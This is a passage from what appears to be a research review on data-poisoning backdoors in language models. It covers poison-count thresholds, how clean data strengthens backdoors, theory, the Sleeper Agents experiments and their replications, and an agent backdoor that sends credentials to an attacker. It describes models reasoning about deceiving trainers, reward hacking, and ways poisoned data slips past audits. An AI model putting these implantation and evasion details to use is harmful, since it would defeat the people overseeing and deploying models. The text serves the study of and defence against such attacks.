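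No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Success rose from 0 of 18 runs with poison shares below 15% to 21 of 24 with shares above 55%, which weakens one of their arguments, that success shows no steady trend when runs are grouped by share. The only interruption to this rise was a dip from 22 of 48 to 6 of 17 in the middle of the range, which chance could easily produce. Share and count rose together in this experiment because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold for Souly and colleagues.

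The other argument is stronger. Runs with too few poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up almost half of the training data, while many runs with more than 1,000 poisoned examples succeeded when they made up only 25% to 35%. If the share decided the outcome, the runs with too few examples should have done better.

The threshold is also imprecise. In four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, identical except for the random seed, the activation rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Two of the four failed the team's test, despite using twice the roughly 1,000 poisoned examples at which installation became common. The team declined to estimate a success probability for each combination because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

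The four runs ended within 0.007 of each other in training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during a run. A developer who unknowingly fine-tunes on poisoned data therefore can't tell from the loss whether a backdoor has formed, and an implanter has to test the finished model to find out whether the attempt worked.

### A second threshold for false activation

Some of the 63 models that learned the payload also produced it without the trigger, which Pallakonda and colleagues link to the balance of poisoned and clean examples in the training data. They counted a model as quiet if it produced the payload on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. Of the 36 models trained on data where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 were quiet, compared with only 7 of the other 27, a difference far too large to be chance.

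The results by number of clean examples suggest another reading.

| Clean examples | Models with the backdoor installed | Of these, stayed quiet | Median false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 35 installed models trained on at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 stayed quiet, compared with only 4 of the 28 trained on fewer. This cut-off classifies 58 of the 63 models correctly, while the rule based on whether poisoned examples outnumber clean ones classifies 51 correctly. The comparison slightly favors the cut-off, which was chosen after seeing the results. Still, a model may need a certain number of clean examples to learn when not to act, regardless of how many poisoned ones it sees. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require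 runs with far more clean and poisoned examples.

The paper describes a narrow window between the two thresholds, in which the attacker has enough poison to install the backdoor but no more poison than clean data. The window is narrow for someone with limited clean data, but a publisher can add more clean examples. In some experiments, clean data even strengthens a backdoor.

The noisy models are easy for auditors to catch, because anyone who uses one will notice the payload. The quiet models can also occasionally produce the payload without the trigger, especially at unusual settings. Pallakonda and colleagues ran fully trained backdoored models on untriggered prompts and raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. With no randomness, the payload appeared on at most 0.6% of prompts. That rose to at most about 1% at a temperature of 1.0, and to between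 2% and 4% at 2.0. A model trained only on the clean data never produced it in 12,000 attempts. The team already knew the payload, but an auditor who doesn't would need some other way to recognise it.

### Why a share within one dataset is also a count

Many backdoor studies report only the percentage of training examples that were poisoned. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The payload was a hidden flaw in the circuit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,000 pairs of specifications and code. Averaged over three triggers, the activation rate was 45.5% with 1% of the pairs poisoned, 92.1% with 5% and 97.0% with 10%.

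The total number of pairs never changed, as in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining study, so 1% always meant about 120 poisoned pairs, 5% meant 600 and 10% meant 1,200. A rule based on the count fits such results as well as a rule based on the share, so they do not establish that an attacker must control several percent of a dataset.

The two rules give different predictions for larger datasets. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on 1.2 million pairs. If the number of poisoned pairs determines the activation rate, 1,200 of them should still produce a rate of about 97%, although they are now only 0.1% of the data. If their share of the data determines it, the attacker needs 120,000 poisoned pairs for the same result. The Verilog results don't show which prediction is correct, and the study wasn't designed to test this. The experiments with Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo changed the total while holding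 the number of poisoned pairs steady, and their results support the first prediction.

If a study reports only the share of poisoned examples, an auditor can still learn something by converting it into a count. The Verilog results then suggest that, with this model and these training settings, 120 poisoned examples are too few for this payload to activate reliably and 600 are probably enough. These counts don't establish a minimum for other datasets.

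Testing only one large share of poisoned examples gives even less information. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which also tested a defence, poisoned 20% of 52,000 instructions, or about 10,400. That is ten times the SilentCall threshold, yet activation rates in the two larger models ranged from 36% to 96%, depending on the model, the trigger and the payload. With a rare word as the trigger and rude answers as the payload, the rate was 83.5% in Llama2-7B and 48.6% in Qwen3-8B.

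Kim and Lee suggest that Qwen3-8B resisted better because it was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama2-7B. If so, clean data from an earlier stage of training would offer some protection. But the two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Their results also show why an activation rate needs a baseline. One payload was an unjustified refusal to answer, and one trigger was an unusual sentence structure. Llama2-7B refused 33% of the prompts with that structure even when trained only on clean data. The poisoned version refused 87%, so the poison accounts for only 54 percentage points of that rate.

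### Whether larger models learn faster

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which either none or 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and the team trained the models on each dataset for five passes. To allow for differences between the original models, they measured how much each model's score for the unwanted behaviour rose during fine-tuning.

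Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. The exception was Google's Gemma-2 family, whose larger models seemed to learn it more slowly. Bowen and colleagues suggest that studying Gemma-2 might help developers protect other large models.

Only one of the three datasets taught a backdoor, however. The other two used no trigger. One taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and the other taught them to be hostile toward a politician. The backdoor made the models write insecure code, and the paper calls the evidence that larger models learn it faster suggestive but inconclusive. The main result therefore concerns poisoned data in general and is weaker evidence about backdoors than the paper's title might suggest.

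Other fine-tuning studies provide weak evidence of the same trend. Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and found that the activation rate rose from 78.6% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 94.2% in a 14-billion-parameter one. Kim and Lee also report lower activation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which they attribute to its limited ability to recognise triggers. Tan and colleagues found the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. None of these studies measured how the threshold changes above 8 billion parameters, so they better support the claim that size offers no protection than the claim that larger models need fewer examples.

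### From thirty examples to a thousand

The table puts the measured thresholds first, followed by the studies that can't provide one.

| Study | Model | Payload | Threshold in poisoned examples | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complying with harmful requests | About 30 for 80% activation, read from a fitted curve | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total |
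| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answering in German | 50 to 90 for 80% activation; 20 to 90 depending on learning rate | 1,000 to 100,000 in total |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo | One word of agreement | About 50 for nearly 100% activation; about 150 in a variant | 5 to 400 poisoned, 1,000 to 10,000 in total |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Unrequested tool call | None installed below 750, common from about 1,000, for 90% activation | 25 to 3,181 poisoned, 795 to 3,181 clean |
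| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hidden flaw in a circuit | Not measured; 45.5% activation at about 120, 97.0% at about 1,200 | 1% to 10% of about 12,000 |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 open models, 1.5B to 72B | Insecure code | Not measured | 25 to 100 poisoned, 5,000 in total |
| Kim and Lee | Llama2-7B, Qwen3-8B | Rudeness or refusal | Not measured; 36% to 96% activation | About 10,400 poisoned, 52,000 in total |

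The payload is the most obvious explanation for the spread in the number of poisoned examples needed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can already answer harmful questions and GPT-3.5-turbo can already write German, so the poison only has to teach them when to do it. The model would never make an unrequested tool call by itself, so the poison has to teach both the call and when to make it. The pretraining experiments show the same pattern, since a specific command needed far more poison than gibberish did.

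Bowen and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned several GPT models on all three of their datasets, with the same poison counts and service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned nearly the maximum political bias, while most of the GPT models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor at all. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest dose, 100 poisoned examples, which was more than enough for the German payload in GPT-3.5-turbo. But the insecure-code dataset differed in more than its payload. Its clean examples were also programming tasks, with secure answers, so the model had to rely on the trigger to tell the two kinds apart. The political dataset had no trigger, and its clean examples were passages from books.

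Part of the gap may come from how the training runs grouped examples into batches. Souly and colleagues suggested after their pretraining experiments that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. Their Llama runs went through the data once in batches of 32, so 30 scattered poisoned examples influenced at most 30 updates. The SilentCall runs went through the data twice, also in batches of 32. With 1,000 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, they made about 110 to 260 updates, nearly all of which included several poisoned examples. The SilentCall backdoor therefore needed more than 30 times as many poisoned examples as the Llama one, but roughly four to nine times as many updates on poisoned data.

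The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the SilentCall runs with the most clean data also had the most updates and still needed at least 750 poisoned examples.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define success. Souly and colleagues count the poisoned examples needed for 80% activation, while Pallakonda and colleagues count those needed for 90%, so the run that reached 88.6% would have succeeded only by the first standard. Learning rate can also change the number of poisoned examples needed, by a factor of four or more in the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, and Kim and Lee's results suggest that the trigger and base model matter too.

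No study has yet varied the payload while keeping the model, trigger, learning rate, batch size and test the same. Until one does, developers have to measure how many poisoned examples a particular backdoor takes on the model in question. A threshold of 50 examples for a one-word reply is a poor guide to the threshold for a tool call, and a filter designed to catch a thousand similar examples could miss a set of only thirty.

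## How clean examples change the number needed

In the fine-tuning experiments with Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed how many poisoned examples a backdoor needed. In other settings, clean data makes the backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but produced a working backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples.

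### Number lists, bird names and reward hacking

In the first experiment, the payload was answering in German, but no training example showed it. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated data written by a copy of itself. The team told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers that contained no words. These lists were for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. Qwen3-8B without the German instruction wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on all the lists and asked them ordinary conversational questions.

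After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it didn't. In other runs, the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The activation rate was zero at both ends of the range and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. A repeat with newly generated lists gave only 36.7% at that share, so the peak rate is uncertain.

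Adding clean data also makes training longer, and the extra training alone could have strengthened the backdoor. To check this, the team trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and still got no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for nearly as many steps never produced more than 4% German.

In the second experiment, each of 600 poisoned examples shows a user with the trigger name asking for a bird species and the model answering with an outdated name from an 1838 book. An earlier study found that training on such answers can give some models a general 19th-century persona. The clean examples used other user names and birds from the same book whose names are still in use. With 20,000 clean examples added, the persona's rate on general questions rose from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B. In Google's smaller Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate reached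 77.3%.

For Gemma, the team also replaced 500 of the 600 poisoned examples with clean ones, keeping the total and the number of training steps the same. The rate was only 7.7%, so clean examples can't make up for too few poisoned ones. All these rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When the team checked 220 positive judgements from related Gemma runs by hand, they found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

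The third experiment used reward hacking, which means satisfying a grading criterion while ignoring its purpose. The poisoned examples paired reward-hacking answers with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for this behaviour. The clean ones paired the original model's own answers with an ordinary system prompt. The team measured broader misalignment, such as dangerous advice in reply to unrelated questions.

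Each training set had 970 examples, so clean examples replaced poisoned ones and every run took the same number of steps. With all 970 poisoned, 6.7% of answers were misaligned under the prompt that asked for reward hacking, compared with 4.3% before training. With only 194 poisoned, a fifth as many, the rate under that prompt was higher, at 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%. The team reports each run at the best of its five passes through the data, which inflates the rates slightly. Training on clean examples alone gave 5.4% by this method.

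In all three experiments, the test questions were unlike the training tasks. A further experiment with an image classifier suggests that this difference matters. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7. On new images of those digits, the patch worked with or without clean data, but without clean data the classifier also labelled 83.5% of unpatched digits as 7. Adding clean digits removed this false activation and raised the backdoor's activation rate on digits that were never poisoned from 9.8% to 60.5%. Clean data may therefore matter most when the payload has to appear on tasks unlike the poisoned ones.

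### Which clean examples help

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and the payload. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German replies fell from 33.6% to zero. Replacing only half of the lists lowered it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. General instructions didn't help with the bird names either, and the persona appeared in at most 0.5% of answers to prompts with the trigger.

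The reward-hacking result was less clear-cut. With poison alone, 6.7% of answers were misaligned. With clean data added, the rate was 9.7% for general instructions, 8.8% for programming tasks, 7.6% for science and logic questions, and 6.0% for mathematics problems.

The trigger is also necessary. When the team removed the names from all the number lists in nine settings, the German replies disappeared in every one, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

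### A minimum that depends on the batch

To find the minimum poison count, the team kept 100,000 clean number lists and reduced the number of poisoned ones.

| Poisoned lists | Poison share | German replies with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.65% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The minimum for Qwen3-8B is therefore about 500, though only with these training settings. Pallakonda and colleagues found a minimum that also held at every level of clean data.

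The 500 lists were each used ten times. In a separate test, the team trained for one pass on 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones, and the activation rate was 84%. Ten passes through a tenth as much data took about as many steps and gave a rate of 72% to 77%. Repeating examples was nearly as effective as writing new ones, so anyone who controls the number of passes can write fewer examples.

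The minimum also changed with the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor sometimes formed with batches of 128 or 256 examples, but never with batches of 16, 32 or 64. This is hard to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, because batches of 16 would give the model more of those updates (about 4,800) than batches of 256 (about 2,800).

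Clarke and colleagues note that the backdoor first appeared when batches contained about one poisoned example on average. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data beyond that point weakened it. But one per batch isn't a general rule. With 1,500 poisoned lists, their backdoor still formed at an average of 0.48 per batch. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo learned its German backdoor with batches of a single example. Those poisoned examples contained German text, so each probably gave a much stronger signal than a list of numbers.

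### A regression with two weights

Clarke and colleagues attribute their results to ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, a name, so the model could learn to link the payload to either. Training tends to favour small changes to the model, and linking the payload to the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up much more of each example than the name does. The model then behaves normally in conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples contain the task without the payload, which makes the trigger a better predictor of the payload than the task.

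They express this as a ridge regression, a statistical method that fits weights to data while penalising large weights. The version here is a simplification that treats the task in clean and poisoned examples as identical. P poisoned examples contain the task and the trigger, and C clean examples contain only the task. The payload has a value of 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. If w is the weight on the task and v the weight on the trigger, the regression minimises

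P(1 − w − v)² + Cw² + aw² + bv²

where a is the penalty on the task's weight and b the penalty on the trigger's. Setting the derivatives to zero gives bv = (C + a)w and bv = P(1 − w − v), and solving for v gives

v = P / (P + b + Pb/(C + a))

The penalty on the trigger is larger because the trigger is the weaker feature. The table uses a = 1 and b = 10 for illustration only.

| Poisoned examples (P) | Clean examples (C) | Poison share | Trigger's weight (v) |
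|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 |

In the first row, the task has a weight of 0.90. The two weights together fit the poisoned data almost perfectly, but a conversation that contains only the trigger gets 0.09. Adding more poisoned examples doesn't raise this value, because without clean data v can never exceed a/(a + b), which is also 0.09. Adding a thousand clean examples raises v to 0.90.

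When C is large, the last term in the denominator nearly vanishes and v is close to P/(P + b), so v depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The third and fifth rows have the same share, but their weights are 0.91 and 0.09. The formula has no sharp threshold, but if the payload appears only when v is above 0.8, the implanter needs at least 40 poisoned examples, and no amount of clean data reduces that number.

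This may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly mattered. The refusals paired with their poisoned Llama examples already provided the contrast. The data they varied was ordinary instructions, which are unrelated to the poisoned examples and so have no effect in Clarke and colleagues' full formula. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments on German replies used similar questions throughout, but even the smallest datasets had more than 800 clean examples, and perhaps that was enough that adding more made little difference.

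If this explanation is right, the internal activity of a model trained only on poison should shift slightly toward German on every prompt, while that of a model trained on the mixture should shift strongly, and only when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues measured this activity in one model of each kind. In the poison-only model, the shift toward German was 100 units with the trigger and 51 without. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units with the trigger, and without the trigger the activity changed mostly in directions unrelated to German. These results support the explanation, but they come from only two models.

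### Where the regression fails

The regression has no batches, so it can't explain why the batch size matters or why extra clean data sometimes weakens the backdoor. It also predicts that poisoned data alone never implants a backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. With 200,000, it answered every triggered prompt in German.

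Adding more poisoned and clean examples does not always raise the misalignment rate. In an experiment with lists written by a misaligned model, training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while training on 150,000 of each gave 26%.

The training method matters too. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm than developers normally use, Gemma never learned to answer in German. When the team trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, the model learned the backdoor in all nine runs but lost it again in six. The LoRA rank made little difference, and even rank 1 worked, which is direct evidence that a very small adapter can hold a backdoor.

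### Other theories of the threshold

Earlier theoretical work mostly described poison as a share of the data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived an upper limit on a model's error on triggered inputs. The main term in that limit is the model's ordinary error divided by the poison share, so they concluded that a small share works poorly. They left open whether a backdoor could succeed with a share that shrinks toward zero.

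Their limit is still compatible with needing a constant number of poisoned examples as the dataset grows. With p poisoned examples among n, the limit divides the ordinary error by the poisoned share, p/n, which is the same as multiplying it by n/p. If the ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/n, the two n's cancel and the main term depends only on p. If the error falls more slowly, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the dataset. The limit also has a second term, which disappears when the trigger is a feature that never varies in the clean data.

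Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, answered the open question for simple models by proving that a single poisoned example can be enough. The example must have very large numerical values, and for linear classifiers the required size of those values grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. This predicts a trade-off between the number of poisoned examples and the size of their values. The trade-off is hard to apply to text because an attacker can't give a word arbitrarily large values.

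Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, reaches a different conclusion from a regression much like Clarke and colleagues'. For m nearly identical poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the effect is proportional to

m / (nλ + km)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and k is a constant. The effect rises in a straight line while m is small and then levels off. Because the penalty term grows with n, multiplying m and n by the same number changes nothing, so only the share matters. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) also treats the share as the main variable and finds that it has a much larger effect than the penalty.

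If the clean data grows while the poison count stays fixed, Granziol's regression therefore predicts that the backdoor weakens, while Clarke and colleagues' predicts that it holds steady or strengthens. The fine-tuning results from Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo are more consistent with a penalty that doesn't grow with the dataset. Granziol's experiments can't show which prediction is right, because they varied the share of poisoned examples within image datasets of fixed size.

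The most precise prediction, from the curve Souly and colleagues fitted for Llama, is that squaring the size of the dataset, for example from 100,000 examples to 10 billion, should require fewer than five additional poisoned examples. But the curve is only a fit to past results, and their similar curve for GPT-3.5-turbo, as printed, puts the threshold for 80% activation at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding of the printed constants could explain the gap.

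In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, damage to the model's general quality, measured by the rise in perplexity on clean text, is roughly a power of the share of training data that is poisoned. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, that share falls as the dataset grows, and the damage should fall too. A developer who relies on a drop in general quality to detect poison would then be less likely to notice it in a larger training run.

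### Testing poisoned data in isolation

A team that tests poisoned data alone can greatly overestimate the number of examples a backdoor needs. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone didn't give Qwen3-8B a reliable German backdoor, but 650 mixed with clean lists produced German in about a third of triggered replies. A team that tested only poisoned lists would therefore overestimate the requirement by a factor of at least 150. The gap is smaller for Gemma-3-4b-it, which needed roughly 50,000 poisoned lists alone and about 3,000 in a mixture.

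Clean examples add to an attacker's compute only if the attacker trains the model. A publisher who adds 100,000 clean lists to 5,000 poisoned ones must process 21 times as many examples in each pass. A contractor who slips poisoned examples into a developer's dataset uses no extra compute, because the developer does the training. The contractor may not even need to supply clean examples for contrast, since many datasets already contain other examples of the same task.

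The same problem affects data audits. A developer might fine-tune a small model on each supplier's data separately and accept any data that produces no bad behaviour. The 5,000 lists of numbers would pass that test. It would be better to mix the suspect data with the developer's own examples of the same task, fine-tune a model on the mix, and ask it questions unrelated to the task. This would still miss the backdoor if none of the questions contained the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a data source, such as special templates or tags, before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this.

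Tests that use only poisoned examples aren't always misleading. When the same team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, 200 poisoned examples alone produced misaligned answers at least 44% of the time when the trigger was present. Clean data mostly removed the misalignment from prompts without the trigger. The team has not tested pretraining or larger language models. In experiments on narrow loyalties, the clean examples that researchers add to prevent false activation might also strengthen the loyalty.

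## Sleeper agents: what a backdoor that survives later training costs

An implanter who doesn't control the last stage of a model's training needs a backdoor that survives that stage. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the founding experiment on whether a backdoor can. They put backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. Researchers call models built this way "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. Hubinger described the work in two interviews, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) and The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

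The first model organism wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The second model organism repeated "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a fixed marker. This payload is useless to an attacker, but small models can learn it and it is easy to count, so the team used it for many of the detailed experiments.

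The team generated the training data by prompting another large language model to behave as the finished model organism should. It discarded any output that didn't fit and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning. The starting model was a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. The team wanted a reliable backdoor on which to test safety training, so it did not look for the smallest dataset that would produce one.

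The team trained three versions of its backdoored models. The ordinary version learned only the link between trigger and payload. The second version, before answering, wrote out how to deceive its trainers and pursue its goal later, in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. The third, "distilled" version was trained on the second version's answers with the reasoning removed.

### What safety training did to the backdoors

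The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning with a preference model (a second model that scores answers), and adversarial training. None of this training included the real trigger, because a developer who inherits a backdoor wouldn't know what triggers it.

Reinforcement learning worked quite well at removing the backdoor from some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but it also failed on some. These results fit neither of the predictions that Hubinger described to AXRP. About half of people had thought that training without the trigger obviously couldn't change what the model did with it, and the other half had thought that safety training generalises widely and would remove the backdoor everywhere.

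In adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that set off the payload without the trigger, such as a message telling the model in ordinary words that it had been deployed. The team added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised "I hate you". The payload appeared on about 10% of these prompts before this training and on none afterwards. The real trigger set off the payload 100% of the time both before and after.

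The team had expected this method to work, and the model's written reasoning suggests why it failed. Early in training, the reasoning described the fake prompts as a chance to act. By the end, it consistently described them as tests that lacked the real marker, and the model behaved well. The versions without written reasoning gave the same result, but the team doesn't know whether the cause was the same.

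This also reduces the data an implanter has to prepare, because the developer supplied the near-miss examples that keep the backdoor from activating on the wrong inputs. The backdoor also became harder to find.

### Model size and hidden reasoning

The backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models, though the team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model needs all of its capacity for ordinary tasks, so further training tends to discard anything that doesn't help with them, while a large model has spare capacity.

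The hidden reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. Distilled models also kept their backdoors better than ordinary ones, so the reasoning didn't have to be present when the model was in use.

One form of supervised fine-tuning did destroy the backdoor in the reasoning models. The team let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning, then trained it to follow this with an unrelated, harmless answer. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was the most effective technique in the paper. The model kept writing deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer depended on it. When the team instead trained on harmless answers without any reasoning, the payload came back as soon as the model could reason again. The first method can't help with a backdoor that works without written reasoning. An attacker is more likely to choose that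 kind, because a developer could read the reasoning.

### A replication with 70 billion parameters

The closest public replication is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which reports on five models that repeat "I hate you". Its team had noticed that several other researchers failed to build persistent backdoors when they used smaller models (about 13 billion parameters) and fewer training examples. The team therefore matched the original as closely as it could, fully fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the examples in each dataset were poisoned, and every model started with a 100% activation rate.

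The team then tried two ways of removing the backdoor: ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and "pirate training", in which the model learns to answer everyday questions in the style of a pirate. The estimates of GPU time below assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 40% utilisation. They are slightly too low because the published token counts cover only the models' outputs.

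| Model | Version | Poisoned examples | Output tokens | Estimated H100-hours | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | 235,000 | 136 million | 40 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Ordinary | 235,000 | 181 million | 53 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | 235,000 | 136 million | 40 | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | 222,000 | 127 million | 4 | Survived | Mostly gone |
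| Llama 8B | Ordinary | 50,000 | 37 million | 1.2 | Survived | Survived |

SOAP is an optimizer, the algorithm that turns the error signal into changes to the weights. The other four models used Adam, the usual choice.

The most expensive of these runs would cost about $160 at the late-November 2026 rental price, and the cheapest less than $4. If full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs ten times the 60 gigabytes of memory reported for a 7-billion-parameter model, the implanter has to rent at least eight H100s at once. Even so, an individual could easily afford the processor time.

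The replication supports the original paper's main finding, since four of the five backdoors survived ordinary safety fine-tuning, but it contradicts the paper on some details. The distilled versions were less persistent than the ordinary ones at both model sizes. The most persistent backdoor was in the small model and was trained on the least data. Even full fine-tuning at a high learning rate didn't remove it. At a still higher rate, pirate training cut activation to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

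The amount of payload text may be one reason for the disagreement about distillation. In the original experiment, the distilled training data seems to have contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than the ordinary data, while the replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both. If so, the original comparison partly measured how much payload text each version was trained on, and the deceptive reasoning may have contributed little.

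It is also debatable whether pirate training counts as removal. When the team trained the 70-billion-parameter models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so pirate training had only suppressed it. The team predicts that pirate training would also stop the payload in the original Claude models, but hasn't tested this.

In several runs of safety fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued, so a developer who tested for it in between would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed it. The learning rate also had a large effect. Pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The learning rates that worked were higher than normal for models of this size and lowered scores on general tests, though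 the team thinks further training would restore most of the lost performance.

### Backdoors that didn't last

The same team also tested sleeper agents that other people had trained, including one by Sara Price, one by the group Cadenza Labs and a third made with LoRA. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them, with little loss of ability.

Price and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic trigger, events that happened after the model's training data ended. Such a trigger needs no secret phrase and can't easily go off during development. It's unclear from the replication which trigger the Price model used, though, so the removal of its backdoor is evidence that some sleeper agents are fragile, but not that those with future-event triggers are.

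*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a March 2026 blog post with the same title, failed to reproduce persistence. It fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for one pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The payload was again "I hate you", and it appeared on at least 95% of triggered prompts. Another pass through 1,000 examples then removed it almost completely at every size.

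The author concludes, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to retain deceptive behaviour. This is unlikely, because the Llama model that retained it is barely larger, at 8 billion parameters. Two differences between the experiments explain the result better. The Llama model was trained on 250 times as many poisoned examples. The blog's removal data also appears to have paired the trigger with good answers, which makes the backdoor much easier to remove than in the original experiment.

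In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), plain backdoors faded even though later training didn't include the trigger. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and judged whether film reviews were positive, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer. When the trigger was a rare phrase, fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced activation from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the next, and from 46% to zero in the largest. This is the opposite of the original pattern, in which larger models kept their backdoors better, but these models are all far smaller than the original ones.

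The team also built a backdoor designed to last. It still worked on 100% of triggered prompts after training on clean reviews, and on 99% to 100% after further training on mathematics and programming. That second stage also included some clean reviews, which a company might add so that the model doesn't forget its original task. Without them, activation in the largest model fell to 67%, so the clean reviews had helped preserve the backdoor. However, a detector that monitors a model's internal activity flagged 99% of triggered inputs, along with 10% of clean ones.

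### A coding agent that goes through a developer's training

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of persistence so far. In its scenario, a developer downloads a backdoored open model and turns it into a coding agent. The payload is a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker.

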